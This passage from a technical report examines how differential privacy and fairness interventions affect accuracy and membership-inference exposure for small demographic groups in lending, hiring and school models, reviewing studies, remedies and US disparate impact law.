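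Some apparent leaks come from general patterns in the data. In *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (2022), an attack on an income model correctly guessed marital status for 85.9% of women and 62.4% of men. The data appears to be the Adult dataset, in which roughly five in six women are unmarried and three in five men are married, so guessing that every woman is unmarried and every man is married would do nearly as well. Differential privacy would not prevent that kind of guess.

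### Small groups and unusual records

In *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks* (2022), Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues trained 200 small neural networks on random halves of the Adult dataset and attacked each one. The table shows the average results by race. The third column is the difference between a network's accuracy on its training records and on new ones.

| Group | Records in the dataset | Extra accuracy on training records (points) | Attack's advantage over guessing (points) |
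|---|---|---|---|
| White | 38,903 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Black | 4,228 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1,303 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| Native American | 435 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Other | 353 | 4.9 | 3.3 |

The most exposed group was nearly six times as exposed as White people, although attacks on that group were still only 53% accurate. Group size does not explain the whole pattern, because Native Americans were one of the smallest groups but had little extra exposure. Exposure was highest where the network did much better on its training records than on new people. The estimates for the two smallest groups varied widely between networks.

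A group's size still affects how exposed its members are when other things are equal. *Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability* (2019) describes an image dataset in which pictures of cars were less exposed than average when every category was the same size. As the researchers removed car pictures from the training data, the remaining ones became more exposed.

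### Why the same people may lose either way

Suppose a model estimates each group of borrowers' repayment rate from that group's records alone. If three of four self-employed borrowers with a foreign credit history repaid, the estimate is 75%. Without one of those repayers, it would be 67%. In a larger group, where 300 of 400 borrowers repaid, removing one repayer changes the estimate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

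The 8-point change is much easier for an attacker to detect, but it is also how the model learns anything about this rare kind of borrower. Differential privacy limits the change, which protects the borrower but makes the estimate less accurate. *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) likewise explains that models rely more on memorising individual records for small groups, and that private training suppresses memorisation.

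In linear models, a record's exposure depends on how unusual it is and how badly the model fits it (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026, *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*). Both factors also tend to make the record's gradient larger, so the unusual borrower in the earlier DP-SGD example is likely to be among the most exposed when training is not private.

The people most exposed by non-private training probably only partly overlap with those who lose the most accuracy under private training. In the earlier experiments on the Adult dataset, men lost more accuracy than women under private training, although they were the larger group. No study has measured both exposure and accuracy loss for the same people in a real lender's, employer's or school's records.

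### When training for fairness adds exposure

In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, Chang and Shokri (2020) tested whether making a model fairer also makes it leak more about its training data. They trained decision trees on half of 16,672 law school records, with and without a constraint that gave white and non-white students almost equal error rates on the training data. Each cell gives the average without the constraint, then with it.

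| Students | Share of data | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new students | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white, unfavourable outcome | 2.3% | 70.1% → 54.5% | 28.6% → 23.3% | 72.6% → 74.5% |
| White, unfavourable outcome | 2.7% | 43.4% → 54.3% | 10.8% → 11.8% | 71.1% → 81.8% |
| Non-white, favourable outcome | 13.5% | 99.0% → 99.6% | 92.2% → 94.0% | 54.1% → 55.5% |
| White, favourable outcome | 81.5% | 99.8% → 99.7% | 98.6% → 98.1% | 51.0% → 51.5% |

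For white students with an unfavourable outcome, the constraint raised accuracy by 11 points on training records but by only 1 point on new students, because the model had mostly memorised the training records. The attack's accuracy also rose by 11 points, so these students were more exposed and gained almost nothing.

Chang and Shokri conclude that fairness constraints raise the exposure of the "unprivileged" subgroup, by which they mean the subgroup the model fits worst. Judging by the group sizes, that subgroup here is white students with a bad outcome, so the result does not show that fairness training mainly exposes racial minorities. The effect also depends on how much the model can memorise. The constraints raised the subgroup's exposure from 56% to 58% in shallower trees and from 87% to 96% in deeper ones.

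Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, got a different result with neural networks trained on photographs of faces. Existing attacks worked less well on the fairer models, because fairness training made them less confident about most of their training data. But an attacker who could compare the fairer model with the original did better than before. That could matter to a lender that replaces a biased model after outsiders have had access to it.

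### The 2026 audit

Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, tested more combinations of models and fairness methods. They used a synthetic dataset and ten versions of six real ones, which cover German credit applicants (1,000 records), law students (20,798 and 22,342), bank marketing (30,448), re-arrest (6,172) and health care use (15,830). They split each dataset into four subgroups by a characteristic such as race, sex or age and by whether the person's actual outcome was favourable.

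They trained decision trees, random forests and neural networks, with and without five fairness methods, and ran three kinds of membership attack. They also trained private random forests, with ε between 1 and 50, and private neural networks using DP-SGD at ε = 8. The results are averages over 20 runs.

The smallest subgroups were consistently the most exposed, and no fairness method changed that. The methods' effect on exposure also varied. The type of constraint Chang and Shokri used reduced exposure most in random forests but did poorly in single decision trees, the kind of model they had tested. The fairness methods changed overall accuracy by at most about 3 points but some subgroups' accuracy by as much as 33 points.

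Differential privacy usually brought the attacks to within 2 points of guessing. The table shows how DP-SGD changed accuracy, in percentage points, without a fairness method. The bank data compares people under 25 with older people, and the other rows compare non-white people with white people.

| Data | Under 25 or non-white, unfavourable | Under 25 or non-white, favourable | 25 and over or white, unfavourable | 25 and over or white, favourable |
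|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | +12.9 | −48.7 | +4.0 | −43.6 |
| Re-arrest | −2.9 | −7.6 | +8.6 | −26.3 |
| Health care use | +2.3 | −27.1 | +9.5 | −48.8 |
| Law school | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the first three datasets, the accuracy losses depended more on people's outcomes than on their age or race. The private networks seem to have predicted an unfavourable outcome for many more people. If the subgroups make up the same shares of the bank data as in Chang and Shokri's version, overall accuracy fell by only about 2 points, which would hide losses of 44 and 49 points among people with a favourable outcome.

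The zeros for law school are not reassuring, because even without differential privacy the network was right about fewer than 5% of the students with an unfavourable outcome, so its accuracy for them could hardly fall.

Suleymanov and colleagues also report that one subgroup lost accuracy and remained exposed despite private training. In the re-arrest data, white defendants with a favourable outcome were measurably exposed in four of five tests of private random forests at ε = 3 and in all five at ε = 5, and accuracy for them fell by up to 49 points. The paper's text describes every other subgroup as protected, but its detailed results show white defendants with an unfavourable outcome exposed at ε = 3 and protected at ε = 5. A larger ε means weaker privacy, which should not protect people better, so measurement error may explain part of this result.

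The attack in those tests is a likely source of error because, for each subgroup, it uses the cutoff that best separates members from non-members in the same records used to score it. Kulynych and colleagues tried a similar attack on a model that ignored its training data and so could not leak anything. The attack still showed an advantage of about 4 points in a subgroup of 50 people. Averaging over 20 runs does not remove this bias. The bias should matter less for Chang and Shokri's main result, which compares two models attacked in the same way.

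### When the risk may be small enough

The case for going without differential privacy is strongest for simple models trained on plenty of data. On Adult, Kulynych and colleagues found that ordinary logistic regression was as accurate as the neural network in the table (84%) but had about a twelfth of its exposure. The attack's advantage was 0.1 points, with no significant difference between racial groups. Differential privacy lowered the model's accuracy by 6 points at ε = 1 and 0.8 points at ε = 10, and at neither setting did it clearly reduce the exposure, which was already close to zero. However, a simple model can be less accurate than a complex one. On hospital records, logistic regression was 10 points less accurate than a small neural network.

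Jebreel and colleagues call membership inference a weak threat under realistic conditions. They count an attack as serious only if, among other things, it works on a model that is not overfitted and at least 95% of the people it flags were in the training data when 10% of all candidates were. They treat a model as not overfitted if its accuracy on training records is at most 10 percentage points higher than on new ones.

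Chang and Shokri's unconstrained law school model passes that test, with 95.9% accuracy on training records and 92.2% on new students. But the gap was 33 points for white students with an unfavourable outcome and 42 points for non-white students with one, so an overall test of overfitting can miss the people most at risk. The 95% standard is also demanding, which makes sense for proving that someone was in the data, but an employer might act on a much weaker suspicion.

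Newer models may leak far more than logistic regression. In *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026) attacked TabPFN and TabICL, two large pre-trained models that make predictions from a table of example records. On maternal health data, the attack's accuracy approached 100% for the most exposed record. A lender that gave its borrowers' files to such a model could not rely on the low figures for simpler models.

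Access controls may be enough when a lender keeps its model to itself and tells applicants only its decision, but this depends on how much more accurate the model is on its training records than on new ones. Kulynych and colleagues prove that this difference equals the best possible advantage for an attacker who can see only whether a prediction is right. It is about 0.1 points for logistic regression on Adult, but 33 points for white law students with an unfavourable outcome, which corresponds to an attack accuracy of 66%.

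Access is also harder to control when a vendor shares one model with many employers, or when a lender explains its decisions. *SoK: Taming the Triangle* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023) reports that explanations can reveal more about outliers and members of minority groups, partly because their records are more likely to appear in the explanations.

Differential privacy protects against an attacker who knows almost everything else about the data, which few real attackers do. A lender might reasonably decide it needs less protection and test its model with simulated attacks instead. It would have to test each group separately, because a low average can hide the exposure of a minority, a practice Kulynych and colleagues warn can become "privacy-washing". But the smallest groups may have too few records for an auditor to tell a real difference in exposure from chance.

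## Tests of remedies

Lenders, employers and schools could try several methods to keep differential privacy from reducing accuracy mainly for one group. Researchers have tested these methods on public benchmark data. Some change a step of DP-SGD, while others change the training data or correct the finished predictions.

### A separate clipping threshold for each group

Clipping can harm a group whose gradients are longer than other people's. Xu and colleagues designed a method called DPSGD-F that gives such a group a higher clipping threshold. It repeats these steps for every batch:

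1. Count how many people in each group have gradients longer than a base threshold, and how many do not.
2. Add noise to these counts.
3. Divide the share of long gradients in each group by the share in the whole batch, add 1, and multiply by the base threshold. This gives the group's own threshold.
4. Clip each person's gradient to their group's threshold, then add noise in proportion to the highest threshold of any group.

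Suppose a batch has 200 borrowers from group A and 50 from group B, and the base threshold is 1. If 20 gradients in group A (10%) and 30 in group B (60%) are longer than 1, the share for the whole batch is 20%. Without the noise in the counts, group A's threshold would be 1.5 and group B's would be 4. The method must then add four times as much noise as DP-SGD would with a threshold of 1, and that noise affects both groups.

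In Xu and colleagues' tests, less clipping improved accuracy more than the extra noise reduced it. DPSGD-F raised accuracy on the rare digit 8s from 25% to 89%, close to the 93% achieved without privacy. On the Adult dataset, the accuracy loss fell from 7.4 points to 2.9 for men and from 2.8 to 1.6 for women. A simpler method that weighted groups only by their size made no difference on Adult, where the larger group has the longer gradients.

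Part of the improvement came from using a higher clipping threshold rather than a separate one for each group. When Xu and colleagues raised the threshold in ordinary DP-SGD from 1 to 5 for all groups, the drop in accuracy on the digit 8 shrank from 68 points to 11, and overall accuracy was slightly better than with DPSGD-F. But accuracy on the digit 2 fell by only 1.5 points, so the gap between the two digits was still almost 10 points, compared with 1.5 points under DPSGD-F.

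The privacy guarantee in these tests is also in some doubt. Esipova and colleagues list the algorithm's steps as they found them in Xu and colleagues' code, and in that list the noise depends on the base threshold instead of the highest one. In the example above, the algorithm would then add only a quarter of the noise the guarantee requires. The list may contain a misprint, because Esipova and colleagues themselves describe the noise as depending on the highest threshold.

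DPSGD-F did less well in later tests. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) compared private training methods at ε = 1. DPSGD-F did worse than ordinary DP-SGD for the worst-off group on both digits and celebrity photographs, although it improved a lot at larger privacy budgets.

The noisy counts may be one reason. In Xu and colleagues' digit test, a batch of 256 images contained about two images of the digit 8, but the noise in each count had a standard deviation of 8. The threshold for the rare digit was therefore largely random at any one step.

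### Shrinking every gradient by the same factor

Esipova and colleagues' method, DPSGD-Global-Adapt, needs no group labels. It multiplies every gradient by C/Z, where C is the usual clipping threshold and Z is a limit meant to exceed the length of nearly every gradient. It clips only gradients longer than Z, and it adjusts Z during training using a noisy count of long gradients.

For the two borrowers in the earlier DP-SGD example, let C be 1 and Z be 4. The typical borrower's gradient shrinks from (0.3, 0.4) to (0.075, 0.1), and the unusual borrower's from (−2.4, 3.2) to (−0.6, 0.8). The sum, (−0.525, 0.9), points in the same direction as it would without privacy. However, the typical borrower contributes a quarter as much as under DP-SGD, while the noise is the same. A higher learning rate can make up for the shorter steps, but it also magnifies the noise.

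On a version of the Adult dataset with equal numbers of women and men, ordinary private training lowered accuracy by 10.6 percentage points for men and 3.6 for women. With DPSGD-Global-Adapt, neither group lost accuracy. It also raised accuracy on the rare digit 8s from 26% to 66%, compared with 84% without privacy.

The DP-SGD model was probably too weak a baseline on Adult. As in Xu and colleagues' test, it was only about as accurate as a rule that predicts a low income for everyone. It also used a learning rate of 0.01, while DPSGD-Global-Adapt used 0.2, so some of the improvement may have come from better settings.

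Demelius and colleagues retested DPSGD-Global-Adapt on their six datasets with many combinations of settings. It beat DP-SGD in most settings on Adult, the employment data and the celebrity photographs, but mostly made no difference on the re-arrest data. When the researchers tuned both methods for accuracy, DPSGD-Global-Adapt significantly narrowed the accuracy gap on the two image datasets but not on any of the four tables, which are more like a lender's or school's records.

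Demelius and colleagues conclude that the method is not reliably fairer than DP-SGD but seldom does harm. An organisation without group labels could reasonably try it, but would still have to check the result for each group. Esipova and colleagues warn that their method is only meant to stop privacy from adding unfairness, so any bias in the non-private model will remain.

### Sampling small groups more often

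Another approach is to include records from small groups in more batches. Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *What You See is What You Get*, using a version of DP-SGD that chooses each record with a probability inversely proportional to its group's share of the data.

Suppose a lender has 9,800 borrowers in group A and 200 in group B, and an average batch contains 100 people. Ordinary sampling gives everyone a 1% chance of being in a batch. To get 50 people from each group, the lender has to give people in group A about a 0.5% chance and people in group B a 25% chance. It is much harder to hide whether someone's data was used when that person appears in a quarter of all batches. The privacy guarantee has to cover that person too, so the lender must add more noise, train for fewer steps or accept a larger ε.

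Weighted sampling cut the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy by 40 to 60 points on the celebrity photographs, with ε between 2 and 12. Overall accuracy fell by about 8 points. It fell much more on a collection of wildlife photographs, where the smallest group had 309 of about 550,000 training images.

The results on the Adult dataset show that this trade-off is hard to judge. Kulynych and colleagues divided people into four groups by sex and whether they had a high income, and trained the private models at an ε of about 0.7.

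| Training method | Overall accuracy | Gap between best and worst groups (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Without privacy | 83.6% | 66 |
| DP-SGD | 80.2% | 85 |
| DPSGD-F | 83.2% | 66 |
| Weighted sampling | 76.6% | 25 |

Weighted sampling needed a noise multiplier of 5 instead of 1 to give a similar privacy guarantee. Its overall accuracy was only about one point higher than predicting a low income for everyone, but that rule would misclassify every high earner, leaving a 100-point accuracy gap between the income groups. The weighted model was much better at identifying high earners but misclassified more people with low incomes. For a lender, the equivalent would be fewer wrongful refusals and more bad loans.

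Cairney-Leeming and colleagues' method, ASC, avoids the extra noise. It regularly checks which group the model fits worst and samples more people from that group. As it samples a group more often, it lowers that group's clipping threshold, so everyone keeps the same privacy guarantee. They compared ASC with DP-SGD, DPSGD-F and a simpler method that multiplies the gradients of poorly fitted groups before clipping them. The table shows accuracy for the worst-off group at ε = 1.

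| Training method | Digits | Celebrity photographs | Bank fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 20.4% | 16.7% | 0.9% |
| DPSGD-F | 5.5% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| Multiplied gradients | 62.8% | 28.3% | 44.9% |
| ASC | 75.2% | 64.4% | 46.3% |

The bank fraud data is the closest of the three to a lender's records. Its four groups are fraudulent and honest applications from people under and over 50. DP-SGD classified almost no applications as fraudulent, so ASC's 46.3% is a large improvement, but tossing a coin for each application would be right about 50% of the time in every group. ASC averaged 57.8% across the four groups, which is better than a coin toss but still poor.

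ASC also protects less than the usual guarantee, because it hides a person's details and outcome but not their group. If a university trained a model on students grouped by disability, ASC would not formally protect the fact that a student was disabled.

### Training many models and letting them vote

Private aggregation of teacher ensembles (PATE) needs neither clipping nor group labels. A lender would divide its borrowers among, say, 50 models called teachers, so that each borrower's record affected only one of them. Each teacher would then predict a label for every record in a separate, non-sensitive dataset, and the lender would count the predictions as votes and add noise to the counts. It would train a "student" model on the winning labels and release only the student.

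If the lender has 200 borrowers from a small group, each of the 50 teachers is trained on about four of them and learns little about the group. Suppose the teachers vote 45 to 5 to approve a typical applicant but only 28 to 22 to approve someone from the small group. If the noise added to each total has a standard deviation of 10, it reverses the first result about 0.2% of the time and the second about 34% of the time. PATE can therefore also harm small groups, and *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) lists it with DP-SGD among methods that can worsen disparities.

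PATE also needs non-sensitive records to train the student model, because it does not protect the people in those records. A lender has plenty of applicants' files, but they are as sensitive as its borrowers' files.

### More data and public pre-training

Adding records from a small group should help because it increases both the group's size and its share of the data. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) proves that, for a simple kind of neural network, the error from privacy falls as a group's share rises. If a lender has records on 10,000 borrowers, 200 of them from a small group, adding 200 more from that group raises its share from 2% to 3.9%. Doubling the data without changing the mix leaves the share at 2%, although the noise still has less effect.

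Finding those records may be difficult. A school cannot enrol more pupils from a small group to improve a model. A lender that has refused most applicants of a certain kind would have to approve some of them to learn whether they repay, and some would default.

A model can also learn general patterns from public data before private training. It then has less to learn from the private records, so it may need fewer training steps or changes to only a few parameters. Berrada and colleagues (2023) found that private training did not widen the gaps between demographic groups in medical image classifiers that were first trained on public data. Arasteh and colleagues also found that private training on medical images largely did not widen gaps by age or sex.

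However, pre-training does not always protect small groups. Kulynych and colleagues started with a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. After ordinary private training on the celebrity photographs, it correctly classified only 29% of blond men, the smallest group, compared with at least 74% of every other group. Weighted sampling raised the figure for blond men to 85%.

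The benefit may well not carry over to credit or student records. A network can reuse what it learned from holiday photographs on X-rays because both contain similar edges and shapes. Tables have no such common features, since one lender's columns may have no match in another's. Few detailed credit or school records are public, and public loan data usually leaves out refused applicants. Pre-trained models for tables, such as TabPFN, could make this approach more practical. A fair test would compare them with simple private models for each group, because a model with few parameters may need little noise.

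### Correcting predictions from private synthetic data

An organisation could also use differential privacy to create artificial records and then train an ordinary model on them. One common approach adds noise to tables of counts, such as income by age, and generates records that match those tables. Anything the organisation does with the artificial records alone has the same privacy guarantee, so it can try hundreds of settings and fairness methods without using more of its privacy budget. This avoids the problem of private tuning.

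Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested fairness methods on such data, using the Adult dataset, re-arrest records, census records from Utah and an artificial dataset with known biases. Methods that changed the finished predictions generally gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness. One of them changes decisions near the cutoff in favour of the disadvantaged group. Giving some training records more weight also narrowed gaps consistently, but it often reduced accuracy. Fairness constraints during training preserved accuracy but narrowed the gaps less.

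The most successful methods are also the hardest for a lender to use. The lender must know each applicant's group at the time of the decision, and two applicants with the same score can be treated differently because they belong to different groups, which the law may forbid.

Another option is to generate the artificial records separately for each group. This can preserve patterns that exist in only one group, but each generator then has fewer real records to learn from. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) therefore presents this method as a trade-off that will not fix every disparity.

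### Randomising only the sensitive attribute

Some studies of local differential privacy, including those by Carey and colleagues and Makhlouf and colleagues, have found that randomising people's sensitive attributes can leave gaps between groups unchanged or make them smaller. These findings don't contradict the results for DP-SGD, because DP-SGD limits the influence of a person's whole record, while these studies randomise a column such as sex or race and can leave everything else accurate.

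Suppose 60% of the 800 borrowers in group A and 40% of the 200 in group B repaid, a gap of 20 points. Under randomised response at ε = 1, each person has a 73% chance of reporting their true group. Each reported group then includes people from the other, so the gap between the reported groups shrinks to about 6 points. This makes the reported group less useful for predicting repayment in a model trained on this data.

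Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, worked out which way of randomising a two-valued attribute shrinks this gap most for a given ε. In the best method, each person in the larger group reports a group chosen by a fair coin toss. People in the smaller group report their true group with probability 1 − e^(−ε)/2, which is 82% at ε = 1. In the example, the gap shrinks to about 4 points.

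On the bar exam data, this method nearly halved the gap between women and men in selection rates, with little change in accuracy. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh also compared it at ε = 1 with FairBalance, which weights training records differently to make a model fairer. On German credit records, their method was more accurate (76.3% against 70.4%), and both methods had the same 19.7-point gap between women and men in the share of favourable cases identified. On students' maths results, both methods were about 92% accurate and had gaps of 5 to 6 points. These comparisons do not include a model trained without either method, so they do not show how much the randomisation itself helped.

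The method weakens the link between the sensitive attribute and the outcome in the training data, so it is useful mainly when a model uses that attribute. If a lender leaves sex and race out of its model, randomising those columns will not change its predictions. The method also leaves each borrower's income, debts and repayment history unprotected, so an attacker could still use them to work out who was in the data.

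Randomising the whole record would protect those details but destroy much of the information. If a record has 20 yes-or-no answers and the total budget is ε = 1, an even split gives each answer a budget of 0.05. Under randomised response, each answer would then have a 51.2% chance of being true, barely better than a coin toss.

### Group labels and the difficulty of checking

DPSGD-F, weighted sampling and ASC all require the group of every person in the training data. This information is sensitive, and the law often restricts its collection or use. Esipova and colleagues add that collecting it exposes people to more harm if someone steals the data. A lender could estimate race from names and addresses, as several audits have done, but estimation errors would give some people the wrong threshold or sampling rate.

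An organisation that uses a method without group labels still needs the labels to check whether the method worked, and the check may itself need privacy protection. Suppose a model is wrong about 20% of people in a small group, and a lender estimates this rate from 200 of them. The lender can protect those 200 people by adding Laplace noise to the number of errors before publishing it. The table shows approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points. Its second row covers wrongful refusals, assuming that only 40 of the 200 people are creditworthy and that the model refuses 20% of those 40.

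| Estimate | No privacy noise | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate among 200 people | ±5.5 | ±5.7 | ±16 |
| Wrongful refusal rate among 40 people | ±12 | ±14 | ±76 |

At ε = 1, most of the uncertainty comes from the group's small size, not from the privacy noise. But a lender that splits a privacy budget of 1 evenly across ten checks has only 0.1 for each. If private training raised the group's error rate from 20% to 25%, there would be ten more errors among the 200 people. The noise at ε = 0.1 has a standard deviation of 14 errors, so a single check could easily miss the change.

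The lender does not need to add noise to a result it keeps to itself. But if it uses the result to choose which model to release, the choice can reveal something about the people in the test, as it can in tuning.

If a lender tests the model on people whose records it did not use for training, each person's record is used only once, so the lender can use the full privacy budget for both training and testing. But a school with only 200 pupils in a group would have to divide them. If it kept 100 for testing, the margin of error would grow from ±5.5 to ±7.8 points even without privacy noise, and the model would have half as many examples of the group to learn from.

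## Use in practice and treatment in law

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a lender, employer or school training a decision model with differential privacy. The unequal losses of accuracy described so far come from experiments, so the harm to real applicants and pupils is still only potential. Whether that harm would be unlawful depends partly on rules that have changed a great deal since 2025.

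### Where organisations use differential privacy

*A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* collects deployments by Apple, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, the US Census Bureau and others. A few involve training a model. Google trains the models that suggest the next word on its phone keyboard with privacy budgets from 0.69 to 10.61, depending on the language. Microsoft uses ε = 4 for a tool that suggests replies to messages. None of the trained models on the list is used to decide who gets a loan, a job or a university place.

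Jobs and education do appear on the list, but only in published statistics and in one system for measuring bias.

| Deployment | What it produces | Privacy budget (ε) |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, Post-Secondary Employment Outcomes | Earnings and employment of college graduates | 3 |
| College Scorecard | Incomes of college graduates | Not given |
| LinkedIn, Labor Market Insights | Which companies are hiring, and for which jobs | 14.4 for each of the two reports |
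| LinkedIn, race and ethnicity estimation | Data for measuring bias in its AI features | 4.5 |

Noise in the earnings figures might mislead someone choosing a college, but it doesn't affect whether the college accepts them. LinkedIn estimates its members' race and ethnicity to find out whether its AI features treat groups differently. Differential privacy helps the company do this, although too much noise could hide a difference between groups.

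A missing entry is weak evidence that nobody is using differential privacy for that purpose. Ted calls the list almost certainly incomplete, and a lender has little reason to publish how it trains its models. Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025), in *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry*, describe a public registry that grew out of a prototype with 21 deployments. When they tested the prototype with 16 practitioners, participants worried that adding an entry could create regulatory risk or invite scrutiny. Lenders might worry more than most because regulators already examine them.

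Companies that use differential privacy tend to choose looser budgets than researchers. *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World* (Khavkin and Toch, 2025) surveyed 140 commercial and government configurations. The median ε was 2.7 for companies and 5.8 for governments and non-profits, compared with 0.1 in a sample of academic research. The comparison is rough because some of these budgets cover only one day of a person's data, and the protection over a year is weaker. The experiments on group accuracy mostly used budgets between about 1 and 10, so they are closer to commercial practice than the academic median suggests.

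### NIST's guidance on bias

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains how to judge claims about differential privacy in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). In an earlier draft, NIST (2023) warned that differential privacy can "magnify or create systemic bias", because the same noise affects small groups more than large ones.

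The draft illustrates this with census data from one district in Massachusetts. At ε = 1, the margin of error for the American Indian population was larger than the population itself, so noise could reduce the published count to zero. Such an error was virtually impossible for the larger racial groups.

NIST's other example is closer to a lending model. NIST trained private classifiers to predict whether people lived in single-family or multi-family housing. At every privacy budget it tested, the classifiers were much more accurate for the majority race than for all other races combined. NIST attributes this to the noise, but it compares the private classifiers only with one another, so part of the gap might have existed without privacy. The budgets in its chart run from about 0.02 to 0.1, which is far stricter than most companies use.

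NIST describes finding and reducing systemic bias as an open area of research. It also advises that private machine learning works best with simple models and very large datasets. These are guidelines, so a lender would not break the law merely by ignoring them.

### How lenders search for fairer models

Lenders already test ordinary models for unequal effects, and their methods suggest how they would treat a differentially private one. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) covers lenders' existing fairness programmes, but not private training. It draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators who worked in or around US lending. None came from smaller institutions or state regulators, and some may have described their own work too favourably.

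All participants at regulated lenders described a dedicated fair lending team. Lenders typically rank each model by risk and check its inputs for protected characteristics and close substitutes. They then test the riskiest models, such as those that approve or price loans, for disparate impact. Outside mortgages, lenders generally do not have applicants' self-reported race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses.

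If the disparity looks too large, many lenders search for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that performs about as well with a smaller disparity. Most participants relied on "drop-one" analysis, which means retraining the model without each input in turn and checking the result. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest one whose performance was within 1% or 2% of the original's. Other lenders accepted no loss of performance. One participant had worked with model builders who argued that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful.

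Another participant called this inconsistent, because lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or even 5% before they retrain it. Private training would make the inconsistency harder to defend. A lender that accepts a one-point drop in AUC for privacy would struggle to argue that it cannot accept the same drop to narrow a racial gap.

A wide search for alternative models also uses up the privacy budget, as ordinary tuning does. By the simplest accounting, training 1,000 candidate models at ε = 5 each would give a total ε of 5,000, and even drop-one analysis with 40 inputs would give 200. The lender could instead search on private synthetic data, if that data were accurate enough.

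### Why model builders cannot see protected data

At many lenders, a "first line" team builds models and a "second line" team tests them for bias. Often only the second line can see applicants' estimated race or other protected characteristics. One engineer told Black and colleagues that when a model failed the test, its builders knew they had to change it but did not know how, because they could not see the analysis.

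Lenders keep this separation because US law also forbids disparate treatment, which means treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. Many fear that using race or sex while building a model would count as disparate treatment, even if the aim were to reduce a disparity. Black and colleagues think this reading is too cautious, but lenders still follow it.

The separation would rule out remedies that use group labels during private training, such as group-specific clipping thresholds and weighted sampling. Firms could still use methods without group labels. They could also still choose among finished models, a practice that the lawyers at one participant's firm had approved.

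Another lender lets its model developers run a tool that estimates a model's bias without showing them anyone's race. The lender limits the number of runs because someone who tested 150 versions of a model might be able to infer the demographic data. Differential privacy addresses this problem by adding noise to the results and tracking the total privacy loss, so the lender could use it to replace a rough limit on runs with a calculated one.

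### The disparate impact test and a private model

US courts developed a three-step test for disparate impact in employment cases and later applied it to credit. Caro and colleagues set it out for lending:

1. The applicant shows that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group.
2. The lender shows that the practice makes its credit assessments more predictive or meets another legitimate business need.
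3. The applicant shows that a less discriminatory alternative could meet the same need.

Suppose a lender replaces its model with a differentially private one at ε = 1. The figures below are invented. The adverse impact ratio is the minority's approval rate divided by the majority's. Under a common rule of thumb from employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

| Model | Majority approved | Minority approved | Adverse impact ratio | AUC |
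|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, no privacy | 60% | 51% | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| New model, ε = 1 | 59% | 44% | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Looser budget, ε = 4 | 60% | 49% | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Different private method, ε = 1 | 59% | 48% | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Minority applicants who were refused would begin their case with the ratio of 0.75. They would probably not have to prove that privacy caused the gap, because they could challenge the new model as a whole. The part of the gap that privacy caused matters when they propose an alternative.

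Because private training has lowered the model's AUC, the lender cannot defend it as more predictive and would have to argue that protecting borrowers' records is itself a legitimate business need. This is reasonable, since the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act already requires financial institutions to safeguard customers' information. However, a 1994 policy statement by US regulators requires a justification to be "manifest" and not "hypothetical" or "speculative". A lender would have good evidence if it had attacked its own old model and identified borrowers in the training data, but a weaker case if it used a simple model and never let outsiders query it. Courts do not appear to have ruled on whether this kind of privacy is a business need.

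The outcome would then depend largely on how the court described the lender's need. If the need is only to predict repayment, the old model is an obvious alternative because it is more accurate and less discriminatory. If the need includes protecting borrowers' records, the applicants have to propose another private model.

The applicants could propose ε = 4. The lender would object that this protects borrowers less, and the formal guarantee is indeed weaker. An attacker's suspicion of 10% can rise to at most 23% at ε = 1, but to 86% at ε = 4. The applicants could reply that these are worst cases and that Microsoft uses ε = 4 for its own private models. They could also ask why the lender chose 1, since Khavkin and Toch found that organisations sometimes choose ε arbitrarily or copy common practice. The lender could answer better if it had based ε on how much an attacker should be allowed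 to learn.

Before Regulation B changed in 2026, the official commentary on the regulation, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, allowed a practice with a disparate impact if the lender's need could not "reasonably be achieved as well" by means with a less disparate impact. It gave no guidance on whether ε = 4 protects borrowers "as well" as ε = 1.

The different private method is the applicants' best option, because it gives the same formal protection and the same AUC as the new model. But such methods have given mixed results on tabular data, so the applicants would need the lender's records to show that this one works on them. The improvement could also be due to chance. If the minority has 1,000 applicants, the rise from 44% to 48% is only 40 approvals, and two runs of the same private training might differ by that many, so both sides would need averages over many runs.

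Applicants have traditionally had the burden of finding the alternative. Caro and colleagues report that officials at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, had begun to say that lenders should search for one themselves. There is very little guidance on this step, and credit cases have rarely reached it.

### Accuracy gaps that approval rates miss

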